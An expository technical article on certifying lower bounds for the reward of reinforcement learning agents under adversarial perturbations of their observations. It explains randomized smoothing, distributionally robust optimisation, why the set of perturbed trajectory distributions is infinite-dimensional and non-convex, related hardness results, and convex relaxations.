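# Distributionally robust optimisation over perturbed state distributions: why it is hard and how convex relaxation makes it tractable

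## Policies that act on perturbed observations

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, now usually a neural network, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn reward. After training, the agent chooses actions based on observations such as camera frames, GPS readings and the angles of a robot's joints. These observations can be wrong because sensors are noisy or because somebody has tampered with the signal, and researchers have known since 2017 that very small, carefully chosen errors can severely degrade a capable agent's performance. Robustness certification aims to prove a lower bound on the agent's expected reward that holds for any tampering below a stated size. One way to compute such a bound comes from distributionally robust optimisation, a field of operations research that studies how bad an average can get when the exact probability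 distribution is unknown.

The usual model of the agent's task is a Markov decision process. At step t the world is in a state s_t, a list of d numbers. The agent picks an action a_t and collects a reward r(s_t, a_t), and the world moves to a new state s_{t+1}, drawn from a distribution P(· | s_t, a_t) that depends only on the current state and action. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing, and it assigns to every state a probability distribution over actions. An episode lasts T steps, and its cumulative reward is

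J = Σ γ^t r(s_t, a_t), summed over t = 1, …, T,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Since both the world and the policy can be random, the usual measure of a policy is the expected value of J.

### An attack on what the agent sees

The attacker adds a vector δ_t to the observation at step t, so the agent sees s_t + δ_t and draws its action from π(s_t + δ_t). The reward and the next state still depend on the true state s_t and the action. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, named this setting the state-adversarial Markov decision process and illustrated it with a car that plans its route from GPS. A wrong reading doesn't change the car's position, but a route planned from the wrong place can run into a wall. In the older theory of robust Markov decision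 processes, the agent sees the true state and an adversary picks the transition probabilities, which suits an unexpected change in a robot's mass better than a faulty sensor.

Not all papers on certification leave the true state unperturbed. *ReCePS* (Mu, Marcolino and colleagues, 2023) defines the attacker's goal in terms of rewards at the true states, but its formal definition of a perturbed episode computes the next state from s_t + δ_t. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (Li, Panda and Xiang, 2026) extends the same method but leaves the true state unperturbed throughout, as in the GPS example.

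With no limit on δ_t the attacker could show the agent anything at all. The limit is a budget ε on the total size of the changes. Writing δ for the whole sequence (δ_1, …, δ_T), Li and colleagues require

‖δ‖ₚ = (‖δ_1‖ₚᵖ + … + ‖δ_T‖ₚᵖ)^(1/p) ≤ ε

for some finite p of at least 1. With p = 1 the norm adds up the absolute changes. With p = 2 it is the ordinary length of all the changes strung together into one long vector.

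A single budget for the episode lets the attacker choose when to use it. If p = 2 and ε = 1, the attacker can make a hundred changes of size 0.1 or one change of size 1. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Levine and Feizi, 2021) justifies this with the video game Pong, where misplacing the ball does far more harm when it is about to reach the paddle than when it is flying away. Much of the work on training robust agents instead limits each step separately. For instance, *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) puts the same limit on every coordinate of every observation.

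### Worst-case reward and certificates

The worst-case expected reward of a policy is the smallest value of E[J] that any attack with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε can produce. A certificate is a number c together with a proof that this smallest value is at least c. If rewards are never negative, c = 0 is a valid certificate for every policy, but it is hard to prove a bound close to the true minimum.

Each attack puts an upper bound on the worst-case reward, because the worst case is at least as bad as the result of that attack. A failed attack is only weak evidence that a policy is robust. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) make this point about image classifiers in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noting that stronger attacks later broke many defences that had looked sound.

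Reinforcement learning has gone through the same cycle. The state-adversarial paper of 2020 also proposed a defence that trains agents to act similarly on nearby observations. Agents trained this way did much better than earlier ones against the strong attacks of the time. A year later, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) used reinforcement learning to train the attacker itself in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*. On two simulated walking robots, an earlier strong attack had made an undefended agent stop and collect a small positive reward. The learned attack made the undefended agent move in the opposite direction and collect a large negative reward. It also lowered the reward of agents with the 2020 defence. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) cites work from 2023 in which state-of-the-art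 robust agents were still vulnerable to a new kind of perturbation.

In a small, finite environment, one can compute the worst attack exactly. Once the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker's problem is also a Markov decision process, with the agent's losses as reward, and standard methods solve it. Zhang and colleagues did this for an agent walking on a grid towards a target worth +1, past traps worth −1. The agent's policy was optimal and stored in a table, so a neural network could not have caused its failures. An attacker who could shift the observed position by one cell still made the agent step into a trap repeatedly. With continuous states and neural networks, however, a learned attacker is only approximately optimal, so the agent's reward under its attack is just another upper bound on the worst-case reward. A lower bound requires a different method.

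### Smoothed policies

Most certificates of this kind require the defender to modify the agent by adding random noise Δ_t to each observation before the policy acts. The noise is drawn afresh at each step from the Gaussian distribution N(0, σ²I), so every coordinate receives independent noise with standard deviation σ. The smoothed policy is π applied to s_t + Δ_t. Cohen and colleagues had analysed the same technique for classifiers, where the smoothed classifier returns the most probable label under the noise. Kumar and colleagues extended it to reinforcement learning, where the agent acts on a single noisy observation at each step.

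When noise is added to a policy's observations, a change that is small relative to the noise's standard deviation σ has a limited effect on the action probabilities, whatever the policy. For example, suppose a policy steers right whenever a single sensor reads above 0.5. At a true value of 0.49 it steers left, and an attacker who raises the reading by 0.02 makes it steer right every time. With noise of σ = 0.1, the agent steers right 46% of the time without the attack and 54% of the time with it, so the attack raises the probability by 8 percentage points instead of 100.

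The added noise gives the agent worse information even when nobody attacks. In the image experiments of Cohen and colleagues, ordinary accuracy on ImageNet fell from 67% to 44% as σ rose from 0.25 to 1. A certificate obtained this way also covers only the smoothed policy, not the original policy running without noise.

An agent that adds Gaussian noise to s_t before acting is acting on an observation o_t drawn from N(s_t, σ²I). Under attack, the noise is added to s_t + δ_t instead, so the agent draws o_t from N(s_t + δ_t, σ²I), which has a shifted mean but the same covariance. This depends on the attacker choosing δ_t before the noise at step t is drawn. In the model of Kumar and colleagues, the attacker must do so, but can base δ_t on everything that has happened so far, including the noise at earlier steps.

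### Distributions over whole episodes

Call the full record of an episode a trajectory, τ = (s_1, o_1, a_1, …, s_T, o_T, a_T). When there is smoothing noise but no attack, the probability density of a trajectory is a product with three terms for each step:

p(τ) = ∏ P(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) · N(o_t; s_t, σ²I) · π(a_t | o_t),

where t runs from 1 to T and N(o; m, σ²I) is the Gaussian density with mean m at the point o. The first term is the world's move, the second the noisy observation and the third the policy's choice. This p is the reference distribution (it has nothing to do with the number p in the norm). An attack turns it into

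q(τ) = ∏ P(s_t | s_{t−1}, a_{t−1}) · N(o_t; s_t + δ_t, σ²I) · π(a_t | o_t).

Li and colleagues write δ as one fixed list of vectors. If the attacker adapts, δ_t in the same formula is a function of the trajectory up to s_t.

The two products differ only in the mean of the observation term. This difference also affects later steps, because a shifted observation makes a different action more likely, and that action leads to different states, which the agent then observes. Let D, the perturbed set, be the set of all distributions q that an attacker within the budget can cause. The worst-case expected reward is then the minimum of E_q[J] over all q in D. This is the same problem as before, except that the search is now over distributions instead of attacks.

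### Worst cases over sets of distributions

Distributionally robust optimisation studies problems of this form. In general, a decision-maker must choose x to limit a loss ℓ(x, Z) that depends on a random quantity Z, knowing only that the distribution of Z lies in a given set, called the ambiguity set. The aim is to choose the x with the smallest worst-case expected loss over this set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, trace the idea to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who must order stock knowing only the mean and variance of demand.

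Distributionally robust optimisation falls between stochastic programming, which assumes a single distribution, and classical robust optimisation, which ignores probabilities and plans for the worst single outcome. For an agent that either wins or loses a game, the worst outcome is a loss under almost any policy, so classical robust optimisation could not tell a good policy from a bad one, but comparing their lowest probabilities of winning over the ambiguity set D can. In certification the policy is already fixed, so only the inner problem remains, which is to find the policy's minimum expected reward over D instead of its maximum expected loss.

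The difficulty depends largely on whether the set is convex. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its members. For two distributions q₁ and q₂, the points on that line are the mixtures λq₁ + (1 − λ)q₂, with λ between 0 and 1. One can sample from a mixture by tossing a coin that comes up heads with probability λ, then running an episode from q₁ on heads or q₂ on tails.

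Expected reward behaves very simply under mixing. If it is 0.9 under q₁ and 0.7 under q₂, then under an even mixture it is 0.8, and in general

E[J] under the mixture = λ E[J] under q₁ + (1 − λ) E[J] under q₂.

Expectation is a linear function of the distribution, however complicated J is as a function of the trajectory, so any local minimum of the expected reward over a convex set is also a global minimum. Suppose q is a local minimum, but some distant q′ in the set has a lower expected reward. Mixing a little of q′ into q gives a nearby distribution, which is in the set because the set is convex. By linearity, its expected reward is lower than that of q, which contradicts the assumption that q is a local minimum.

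Li and colleagues describe searching over δ directly as non-convex and generally challenging, since the expected reward can rise and fall many times as the attack varies. Optimising over distributions instead makes the objective as simple as possible, but the problem remains difficult because the set D lies in an infinite-dimensional space and need not be convex.

### A running example

The calculations in later sections use a small example. Kumar and colleagues tested their method on a one-round version of Pong that ends as soon as either side scores, typically after about a hundred steps, with reward 1 if the agent scores and 0 otherwise. Suppose the smoothed policy wins a game like this, without discounting, with probability 0.9 when nobody attacks. Since J is 0 or 1, its expectation is the probability of winning, so E_p[J] = 0.9. Let the attacker's l₂ budget ε be half the standard deviation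 σ of the smoothing noise, so ε/σ = 0.5. Only the ratio matters here, so σ could be 0.2 and ε 0.1.

One policy shows what such an attacker can do. Imagine that the agent wins exactly when the noise in one coordinate of its first observation leaves the reading less than 1.28σ above the true value, which happens 90% of the time. An attacker who spends the whole budget on pushing that coordinate up cuts the margin to 0.78σ, and the agent now wins 78.3% of the time. Kumar and colleagues proved that no game and no policy can do worse than this. If a smoothed policy wins with probability w without attack, then under any attack within the budget it wins with probability at least

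Φ(Φ⁻¹(w) − ε/σ),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. For w = 0.9 and ε/σ = 0.5 the formula gives 0.783. So 0.783 is a certificate for the example, and nobody can prove a higher one from these two numbers alone, because the policy just described attains it.

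## Why the search over distributions is infinite-dimensional

A particular policy's worst case may be better than the general bound of 0.783, but finding it exactly requires searching D. Mu and colleagues call this an infinite-dimensional problem. The space containing D is infinite-dimensional, but D itself may have far fewer dimensions, depending on whether the attacker can react to events.

### What has infinitely many dimensions

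The dimension of a search is how many numbers it takes to specify one candidate. A distribution over the faces of a die takes five numbers, since the sixth probability follows from the others. If a sensor can return any real number, a distribution over its readings takes infinitely many, because the density can rise and fall in any number of places. A trajectory contains d real numbers for each state and another d for each observation, so a distribution over trajectories also takes infinitely many.

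An attacker who fixes every change in advance has much less freedom. The attack is a list of dT numbers, which determine q completely because the transition probabilities, the noise and the policy stay the same. In CartPole, one of the test problems Li and colleagues use, the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. The state has four coordinates: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. An attack over 200 steps is therefore a list of 800 numbers. As these numbers vary within the budget, q moves over a surface of at most 800 dimensions inside the space of all trajectory distributions, as a curved sheet of paper is a two-dimensional surface in a room.

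The set D spans infinitely many dimensions, even with one coordinate, one step and an attacker who chooses only the mean of a Gaussian. Take Gaussian densities with the same standard deviation σ and different means m_1 < … < m_k, and suppose that some weighted sum of them is zero everywhere. Dividing the sum by the Gaussian density with mean 0 and standard deviation σ leaves terms of the form c_i exp(m_i o/σ²), where c_i is a positive multiple of the i-th weight. As o grows, the term with the largest mean outgrows all the others, so its weight must be zero. The same argument applies to the next largest, and so on until every weight is zero. The densities are therefore linearly independent, however many there are. Any convex set that contains D also contains their mixtures, so it has infinitely many dimensions too.

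An attacker who reacts to events has an infinite-dimensional choice from the start, because each δ_t is a function of the history, which contains real numbers. Grand-Clément (2026) makes a similar point in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, where an agent's history-dependent policy needs a separate distribution over actions for every finite history. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 10 possible histories at the start, 400 after one step and 16,000 after two. Over an unlimited horizon, the total is infinite.

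The best reactive attack can choose δ_t from the current state, the remaining budget and t alone, because the policy acts only on the current observation and the noise is fresh at each step. This is still a function of d + 1 real numbers at each step, but in principle one can compute it backwards from the last step, as in any Markov decision process. A fixed attack can be harder to compute even though it has far fewer unknowns, because a single δ_t has to work for every state the episode might have reached by step t, which rules out this backward method.

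### Exchanging a hard objective for a hard set

For fixed attacks, the original problem is to minimise F(δ), the expected reward under attack δ, over a ball in dT dimensions. F can have several local minima even when δ is a single number. Suppose an agent makes one noisy observation of a quantity whose true value is 0, and loses if the reading falls below −1.75σ or rises above 1.555σ. Without an attack, it wins with probability 0.9. An attacker with a budget of 0.5σ can lower this probability to 0.842 by pushing the reading up, or to 0.874 by pushing it down. An attacker who starts from a shift of −0.2σ and makes only small improvements ends at −0.5σ and never finds the stronger attack at +0.5σ. When δ has 800 components, F can have very many such local minima.

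F also has no formula when the policy is a neural network and the environment is a simulator, so one can only estimate it by running episodes and averaging the results. Ten thousand episodes estimate a winning probability of 0.9 with a standard error of 0.003, but changing the attack by 0.01σ changes that probability by less than 0.002. Comparing two nearby attacks therefore takes very many episodes.

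Li and colleagues, following Mu and colleagues, change the unknown from δ to q, which makes the objective linear but moves the difficulty into the constraint that q belong to D. A distribution in D must have the true transition probabilities after every state and action, the original policy's action probabilities after every observation, and Gaussian observation noise whose mean is shifted by an amount within the budget. These requirements impose infinitely many conditions on q, so the change of variables helps only if a simpler set can replace D.

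### Why a grid does not help

A continuous distribution is commonly handled by dividing its outcomes into bins. Gao and Kleywegt (2016), in *Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Wasserstein Distance*, describe this as the typical set-up for ambiguity sets based on divergences. Each bin is assigned the share of the observed data that fell into it, and a distribution becomes a finite list of probabilities. Fifty bins may be plenty for a newsvendor's daily demand.

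In CartPole, dividing each coordinate into ten intervals gives 10⁴ cells for the state and another 10⁴ for the noisy observation. With two possible actions, a single step has 2 × 10⁸ cells, three steps have 8 × 10²⁴, and five have about 3 × 10⁴¹. A million simulated episodes can reach at most a million of these cells, so the estimated reference distribution is zero almost everywhere. Gao and Kleywegt point out that for some divergences, including the widely used Kullback–Leibler divergence, a ball around such a distribution contains only distributions that are zero wherever it is zero. The discretised ball would then exclude nearly everything an attacker could cause.

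The cells are also too coarse. If the pole's angle ranges over 24 degrees, each interval covers 2.4 degrees, so a nearly upright pole can share a cell with one that leans noticeably. A valid lower bound would require giving each cell the lowest reward of any trajectory in it. Halving the interval width multiplies the number of cells by 256 for every step.

Working backwards through the reactive attacker's problem needs a much smaller grid, because the grid covers only the current state and the remaining budget. For CartPole, dividing each of the four state coordinates and the budget into ten intervals gives 10⁵ cells per step, which a computer can easily handle. But this method requires the transition probabilities, not just a simulator, and its result is a certificate only if the rounding error has a proven bound. The grid also grows tenfold with each added coordinate, which rules out the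 method for an agent that sees camera frames.

### Linear problems with solutions on a few points

Some linear problems over distributions have simple solutions despite having infinitely many unknowns, for a reason that also applies in ordinary linear programming. If a linear program with n non-negative unknowns and k equality constraints has an optimal solution, it has one in which at most k unknowns are above zero, however large n is. Suppose the unknowns are the probabilities of n outcomes, and the constraints fix the averages of m chosen functions, known as moments, and require the probabilities to sum to 1. There are then k = m + 1 constraints, so some optimal distribution puts all its probability on at most m + 1 outcomes.

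The same holds with infinitely many outcomes, provided that some distribution attains the optimum. Kuhn and colleagues credit Richter (1957) and Rogosinski (1958) with a version that allows m + 2 points, and Pinelis (2016) with the reduction to m + 1, which is the best possible in general. *An Introduction to T-Systems* (2024) traces the result back to a theorem Rosenbloom published in 1952.

If an optimal distribution exists under m moment constraints, then there is also one on at most m + 1 points. Richter's theorem, in the form given by *The multidimensional truncated Moment Problem* (2018), guarantees that for any measure and any n functions, some measure on at most n points gives the functions the same integrals. Applying this to an optimal distribution, with the m moment functions, the constant function 1 and the objective as the functions, gives an equally good distribution on at most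 m + 2 points. With these points fixed, choosing their probabilities is a linear program with m + 1 constraints, so it has an optimal solution that uses at most m + 1 of the points.

For example, suppose a game's score lies between 0 and 10 and averages 8, and we want the smallest possible probability of scoring more than 5. There is one moment constraint, so two points suffice. Putting probability 0.4 on a score of 5 and 0.6 on a score of 10 gives an average of 8 and a probability of 0.6 of scoring more than 5. No distribution gives a smaller probability, because the line (x − 5)/5 never exceeds the function that is 1 for scores above 5 and 0 otherwise, and the average of this line is (8 − 5)/5 = 0.6.

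The theorem also requires that some distribution attain the optimum, which is not always the case. If the question is about scoring *at least* 5, the probability can get arbitrarily close to 0.6, for instance by moving the lower point to 4.999, but it never reaches 0.6, so no optimal distribution exists.

Even if the number of points is known, the search must still find their positions and probabilities. Kuhn and colleagues note that this search over m + 1 points is generally non-convex, because even the average of a linear function multiplies the probabilities by the positions. If each point is a whole trajectory, its position alone has 2dT coordinates.

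Similar theorems hold for ambiguity sets based on optimal transport. Such a set contains every distribution reachable from N equally likely data points by moving probability within a fixed total budget, where longer moves use more of the budget. Gao and Kleywegt proved that if a worst-case distribution exists, there is one on at most N + 1 points. It moves all but one of the data points whole and splits the remaining one between at most two places. *Oracle-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization under Optimal Transport Ambiguity Sets* (Chen, Fattahi and Shafiee, 2026) recounts that earlier results needed N + 3 and then N + 2 points, and gives the first efficient method for finding a solution on N + 1 points when the loss is the maximum of several concave functions. The method reduces the infinite-dimensional search to dividing a single budget among the data points.

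None of these theorems applies directly to D. Gaussian noise spreads the observations over the whole space, so no member of D puts all its probability on finitely many trajectories. Point solutions come from a set's extreme points, the members that are not mixtures of other members. *Extreme points and faces in the moment problem* (2026) gives an example of a convex set of distributions that has none. But as in those theorems, the number of constraints can matter more than the number of unknowns. A divergence ball imposes one constraint besides total probability, and its dual problem has two unknowns.

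### Problems proved to be hard

A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would give a fast algorithm for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. An algorithm is fast if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the input. Unless P = NP, no NP-hard problem has a fast algorithm.

Computing some worst-case expectations is NP-hard even though the objective is linear and the ambiguity set is convex. *Distributionally Robust Optimization under Mean-Covariance Ambiguity Set and Half-Space Support* (2023) cites a proof of this for the expected loss on a weighted sum of random quantities whose means and covariances are known and whose values are restricted. The paper solves a case with two quantities. The difficulty depends heavily on the form of the restriction. Kuhn and colleagues show that if the possible values fill an ellipsoid and the loss is the maximum of finitely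 many quadratic functions, the problem becomes a finite convex program under mild conditions.

The best-known hardness result for sequential decisions concerns robust Markov decision processes, where the adversary picks transition probabilities from a given set. The problem is easy when the set is rectangular, meaning that the adversary's choice in one state does not restrict its choice in another. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* explains that standard step-by-step algorithms still work in this case. Wiesemann, Kuhn and Rustem (2013) proved that without rectangularity, even evaluating a fixed policy can be intractable. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) states the theorem for finitely many states and actions and a set that is a convex polyhedron. In that setting, deciding whether a stationary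 policy's worst-case value exceeds a given number is strongly NP-hard, meaning that it stays hard even if all the numbers in the input are small. Unless P = NP, no algorithm can approximate the worst-case value to within any chosen error ε′ in time polynomial in the input size and log(1/ε′).

Grand-Clément gives a proof based on the Hamiltonian cycle problem, which asks whether a route through a network can visit each of n places once and return to the start. The places become states, and the agent has only one action and collects a reward of 1 whenever it is at the start. The adversary picks any transition matrix that uses only the network's links and whose rows and columns all sum to 1, aiming to keep the agent away from the start. The condition on the columns limits the average return time to n steps. With discount factor γ, the agent's total reward is therefore at least 1/(1 − γⁿ), and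 randomness in the return time with the same average only raises the total. The adversary can reach this minimum exactly when the agent returns after n steps every time, which requires a Hamiltonian cycle. Computing the worst case would therefore show whether a cycle exists.

A second proof, which Grand-Clément found with the help of ChatGPT, needs even less. The adversary chooses one distribution over the n points of a graph, and every new state is drawn from it. The agent earns 1 whenever two successive states are not joined by an edge, which includes staying at the same point. With γ = 1/2, the worst-case value is 1/ω, where ω is the size of the largest group of points that are all joined to one another. If that group has three members, the adversary spreads the probability evenly over them, and the agent earns a reward only when the same point comes up twice in a row, which happens a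 third of the time. Finding ω is NP-hard, so this problem is hard even though the adversary's choice has only n − 1 dimensions.

None of these results proves that certification against observation attacks is NP-hard. A budget for the whole episode links the attacker's choices at different steps, which resembles a lack of rectangularity, but it is a single constraint, whereas the original hard examples used many. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) describes how those examples encode an integer program in a system of linear constraints, and notes that a single constraint on the sum could encode only a very restricted kind of program.

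The two problems share the feature that makes Grand-Clément's examples hard. In both proofs, the adversary's set of transition probabilities is convex, but the probability of a trajectory is a product of several transition probabilities, so averaging two transition matrices is not the same as averaging the trajectory distributions they produce. The density q is also a product over steps, so averaging two attacks is not the same as averaging their trajectory distributions.

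## Why the set of perturbed distributions may not be convex

Mu and colleagues replace D with a larger set partly because D "may not be convex", and Li and colleagues also mention that it may not be. Neither paper gives an example, and one is needed because such claims can be wrong. *Certified Distributional Robustness on Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) makes a similar remark about the set of input distributions that, once noise is added, lie within Wasserstein distance ρ of the original data, but that set is convex. (The Wasserstein distance is the smallest average cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability around.) If two distributions can each be reached at an average cost of at most ρ, then using each transport plan for half of the probability reaches their even mixture, also at an average cost of at most ρ. Adding noise to a mixture gives the mixture of the noisy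 versions.

### Mixtures of shifted Gaussians

The set D of perturbed distributions is not convex if the attacker cannot act at random. Suppose the observation is a single number with distribution N(s, σ²), where s is the true value, and the attacker can shift its mean by at most ε. The attacker can then produce N(s − ε, σ²) or N(s + ε, σ²). An equal mixture of these two has mean s and variance σ² + ε², because each Gaussian's mean is ε away from s. Every shift leaves the variance at σ², so no single shift produces this mixture, and it is not in D.

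In the running example, ε is half of σ, so the mixture's variance is 1.25σ². The mixture still has a single peak and looks much like a Gaussian, but its tails are heavier than they would be without an attack. A reading more than 2σ above the true value occurs 3.7% of the time, up from 2.3%.

More generally, mixing shifts m₁ and m₂ with weights λ and 1 − λ gives a variance of

σ² + λ(1 − λ)(m₁ − m₂)²,

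which is above σ² whenever the shifts differ and both weights are positive. The same calculation works for whole episodes. Two different attacks that are fixed in advance must differ in some coordinate at some step. The observation error o_t − s_t in that coordinate has variance σ² under either attack and a larger variance under any mixture of them. So D contains no point on the line between any two of its members, apart from the ends.

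Kumar and colleagues point out that when the attacker reacts to earlier noise, the errors over several steps no longer follow a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. But two reactive attacks produce the same distribution of histories up to the first step at which they differ. Given a history after which they choose different shifts, the next observation has variance σ² in each coordinate under either attack but a larger variance in some coordinate under a mixture of the two, so no deterministic attack can reproduce the mixture.

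### Mixtures of independent errors

Mixing also creates dependence. Suppose the attacker either raises or lowers two successive observations, both by ε/√2. Under either attack, the two errors are independent. But if a coin flip decides between the attacks, a high first error makes it more likely that both observations were raised, so the second error is also more likely to be high. With ε = σ/2, the correlation between the errors is 1/9. Under a product distribution the correlation would be zero, so the mixture is not a product distribution.

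Yüksel and Saldi (2016), in *Convex Analysis in Decentralized Stochastic Control, Strategic Measures and Optimal Solutions*, prove a general version for teams whose members share a cost but not their information. If each member randomises independently, the set of distributions over everything the team sees and does is not convex, because a mixture of products is generally not a product. They treat one decision-maker who acts at several times as several members of a team, so the result also covers a forgetful attacker. They also show that the set is convex if each member may randomise and knows everything that earlier members saw and did.

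### Attackers who can toss a coin

A real attacker could choose an attack at random before the episode starts. Every attack it might choose stays within the budget, and the resulting trajectory distribution is a mixture of the distributions that the individual attacks cause. The distributions available to such an attacker therefore form the convex hull of D, the smallest convex set that contains D.

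Randomising separately at each step has the same effect only if the attacker remembers what it has done. For example, an even mixture of two attacks could use the whole budget at step 1 in half of episodes and at step 2 in the other half. An attacker who tosses a new coin at each step and forgets the result would use the whole budget twice in a quarter of episodes and not at all in another quarter.

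Whether the set is convex thus depends on whether the model lets the attacker randomise. Li and colleagues define D by a fixed list of changes, which makes it non-convex. Kumar and colleagues allow randomised attackers but prove that an attacker gains nothing by randomising. For any randomised attacker and any event, such as the agent scoring above some threshold, some deterministic attacker makes the event at least as unlikely. This is because the event's probability under a randomised attack is an average over the attacker's possible random choices, and at least one of those choices must give a probability no higher than the average.

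The attacker's own decision process leads to the same conclusion. With the agent's policy π fixed, the attacker's action in state s is the false state ŝ that it shows the agent. *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (2024) writes the transition probabilities and rewards of this process as

P̃(s′ | s, ŝ) = Σ_a π(a | ŝ) P(s′ | s, a) and R̃(s, ŝ) = −Σ_a π(a | ŝ) r(s, a).

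Zhang and colleagues limit which false states the attacker may show by giving all others a reward so low that an optimal attacker never picks them. Under standard conditions, a Markov decision process has a deterministic optimal policy, so an optimal attacker does not need to randomise.

Their limit applies to each state separately. With a budget for the whole episode, the attacker's state also includes the remaining budget b, which starts at εᵖ and falls by ‖δ_t‖ₚᵖ at step t. If V_t(s, b) is the lowest expected reward the attacker can force from step t onwards, then

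V_t(s, b) = min E[γ^t r(s, a) + V_{t+1}(s′, b − ‖δ‖ₚᵖ)],

where the minimum is over all δ with ‖δ‖ₚᵖ ≤ b, the smoothed policy draws the action a at s + δ, and V_{T+1} = 0. An attacker who picks δ at random gets an average of the values for the individual choices, which cannot be below the smallest of them.

Randomness can help the agent, however. Zhang and colleagues construct an environment with three states in which the agent can earn at most 1 per step. With γ = 0.99, the policy that is best without an attacker earns a total of 100, but it earns nothing under attack because the attacker can always show it a state that calls for the wrong action. An agent that chooses between its two actions with equal probability earns 50 in both cases, and no deterministic policy does at least as well under attack from all three starting states. The difference arises because the agent must fix its policy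 first, and the attacker then chooses its attack knowing that policy.

### The same minimum over the convex hull

Since the attacker gains nothing by choosing randomly among the distributions in D, replacing D by its convex hull should leave the worst-case expected reward unchanged. Any member of the hull is a mixture of members of D. Expected reward is linear in the distribution, so the mixture's expected reward is a weighted average of theirs and is at least as large as the smallest of them. The minimum over the hull is therefore no lower than the minimum over D. It is also no higher, because the hull contains D, so the two are equal.

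In the previous section's example, the agent won with probability 0.842 under the best upward attack and 0.874 under the best downward attack. Any mixture of the two attacks gives a probability between these values, and an even mixture gives 0.858.

Non-convexity still hinders algorithms, because a search over single attacks can get stuck at a winning probability of 0.874. A search over the hull can escape this point by mixing in 10% of the upward attack, which lowers the probability to 0.871. But the algorithm must first find the upward attack, and finding the best distribution to mix in requires minimising the expected reward over D, which is the original problem.

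Writing down the convex hull does not make the problem easier. For a single observation, the hull consists of the distributions of s plus Gaussian noise plus an independent random shift of size at most ε. Checking whether a given distribution belongs to the hull requires removing the effect of the noise and testing whether what remains is a valid distribution of shifts. Optimising over the hull requires choosing a distribution over attacks, and at least one optimal choice puts all its probability on a single attack.

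The convex hull of D gives the same minimum as D but is hard to use. In practice, a divergence ball replaces D. The ball contains D and is convex, so it also contains the hull. If the minimum over the ball is too low, the error comes from distributions in the ball that lie outside the hull, not from replacing D with a convex set.

### Objectives other than expected reward

The argument relies on linearity, so it needs checking for agents that care about risk. Li and colleagues certify the exponential utility of the reward,

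(1/β) log E_q[exp(βJ)],

with β < 0. For small β this is approximately the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so a negative β penalises variable rewards. The utility is not linear in q, but the expectation inside the logarithm is. For negative β, the function (1/β) log x decreases with x, so the utility is lowest where E_q[exp(βJ)] is highest. The maximum of a linear function over the hull equals its maximum over D, by the same averaging argument. The worst-case utility is therefore also the same for both sets. This holds for any objective that is a monotone function of a single expectation.

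It can fail for the mean minus the variance, even though this objective looks similar to exponential utility. Suppose an agent's score equals its reading of a quantity whose true value is 10, with σ = 2 and ε = 1. A fixed shift of m gives a Gaussian score with mean 10 + m and variance 4. For Gaussian scores, exponential utility with β = −2 equals the mean minus the variance, so the two objectives have the same value under every fixed shift. The worst fixed shift is −1, which gives 9 − 4 = 5.

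If the attacker shifts the reading up by 1 a quarter of the time and down by 1 otherwise, the mean score is 9.5. The variance is 4.75, because the difference between the two possible means adds to it. The mean minus the variance is therefore 4.75, which is worse than under any fixed attack. The exponential utility of the same mixture is 5.14, which is better than under the worst fixed attack. A guarantee for the mean minus the variance therefore has to specify whether the attacker may randomise, while a guarantee for expected reward or exponential utility does not.

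### Convex relaxations for independent draws

Kharitenko, Fochesato and colleagues (2025) study a non-convex ambiguity set and approximate its convex hull step by step in *Distributionally Robust Optimization over Wasserstein Balls with I.I.D. Structure*. They consider N independent draws from the same unknown distribution P, such as the noise that disturbs a machine at successive moments. P lies within Wasserstein distance ρ of an estimate P̂. The ambiguity set contains the joint distributions P × … × P for all such P, and they seek the largest expected loss over this set. They prove that, under a mild integrability condition, the largest expected loss is the same over the convex hull, even with all the hull's limit points added. They also note that the hull is very difficult to describe explicitly.

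The simplest convex replacement is an ordinary Wasserstein ball of radius Nρ around P̂ × … × P̂, with the transport cost summed over the draws. This ball also includes distributions in which the draws depend on one another, which can cause a large error. Suppose there are two draws, P̂ puts probability 1/2 on each of −1 and 1, and the transport cost is the squared distance. Let the loss be −x₁x₂. If the draws are independent with the same mean m, the expected loss is −m², which is never above zero. But the ball also contains distributions in which the two draws tend to have opposite signs, so the worst-case expected loss over the ball is at least ρ and grows without limit as ρ increases.

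Kharitenko and colleagues tighten the bound by keeping only the exchangeable distributions in the ball, which are those that stay the same when the draws are reordered. The joint distribution of independent draws from the same distribution has this property. The restricted set is still convex, and its worst case is easy to find by averaging the loss over all orderings of the draws and then finding the worst case of that average over the whole ball.

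This doesn't change the bound for the loss −x₁x₂, which is the same in either order. The bound improves mainly when we imagine M draws instead of N, require all M to be exchangeable, and compute the loss from only the first N. Two numbers can have opposite signs, but among three non-zero numbers at least two must share a sign. The more draws there are, the weaker the negative dependence between any two of them must be. In the example, the bound is at most (√ρ + 1)²/(M − 1), which tends to the true value of zero as M grows. With ρ = 1, it is at most 0.1 once M reaches 41.

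As M grows, the sets shrink towards a limit described by de Finetti's theorem, which states that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of independent sequences. Such a mixture is generated by drawing a distribution P at random and then drawing every term independently from P. The convex hull also consists of such mixtures, but every P in them must lie within ρ of P̂, whereas in the limit only the average distance must be at most ρ.

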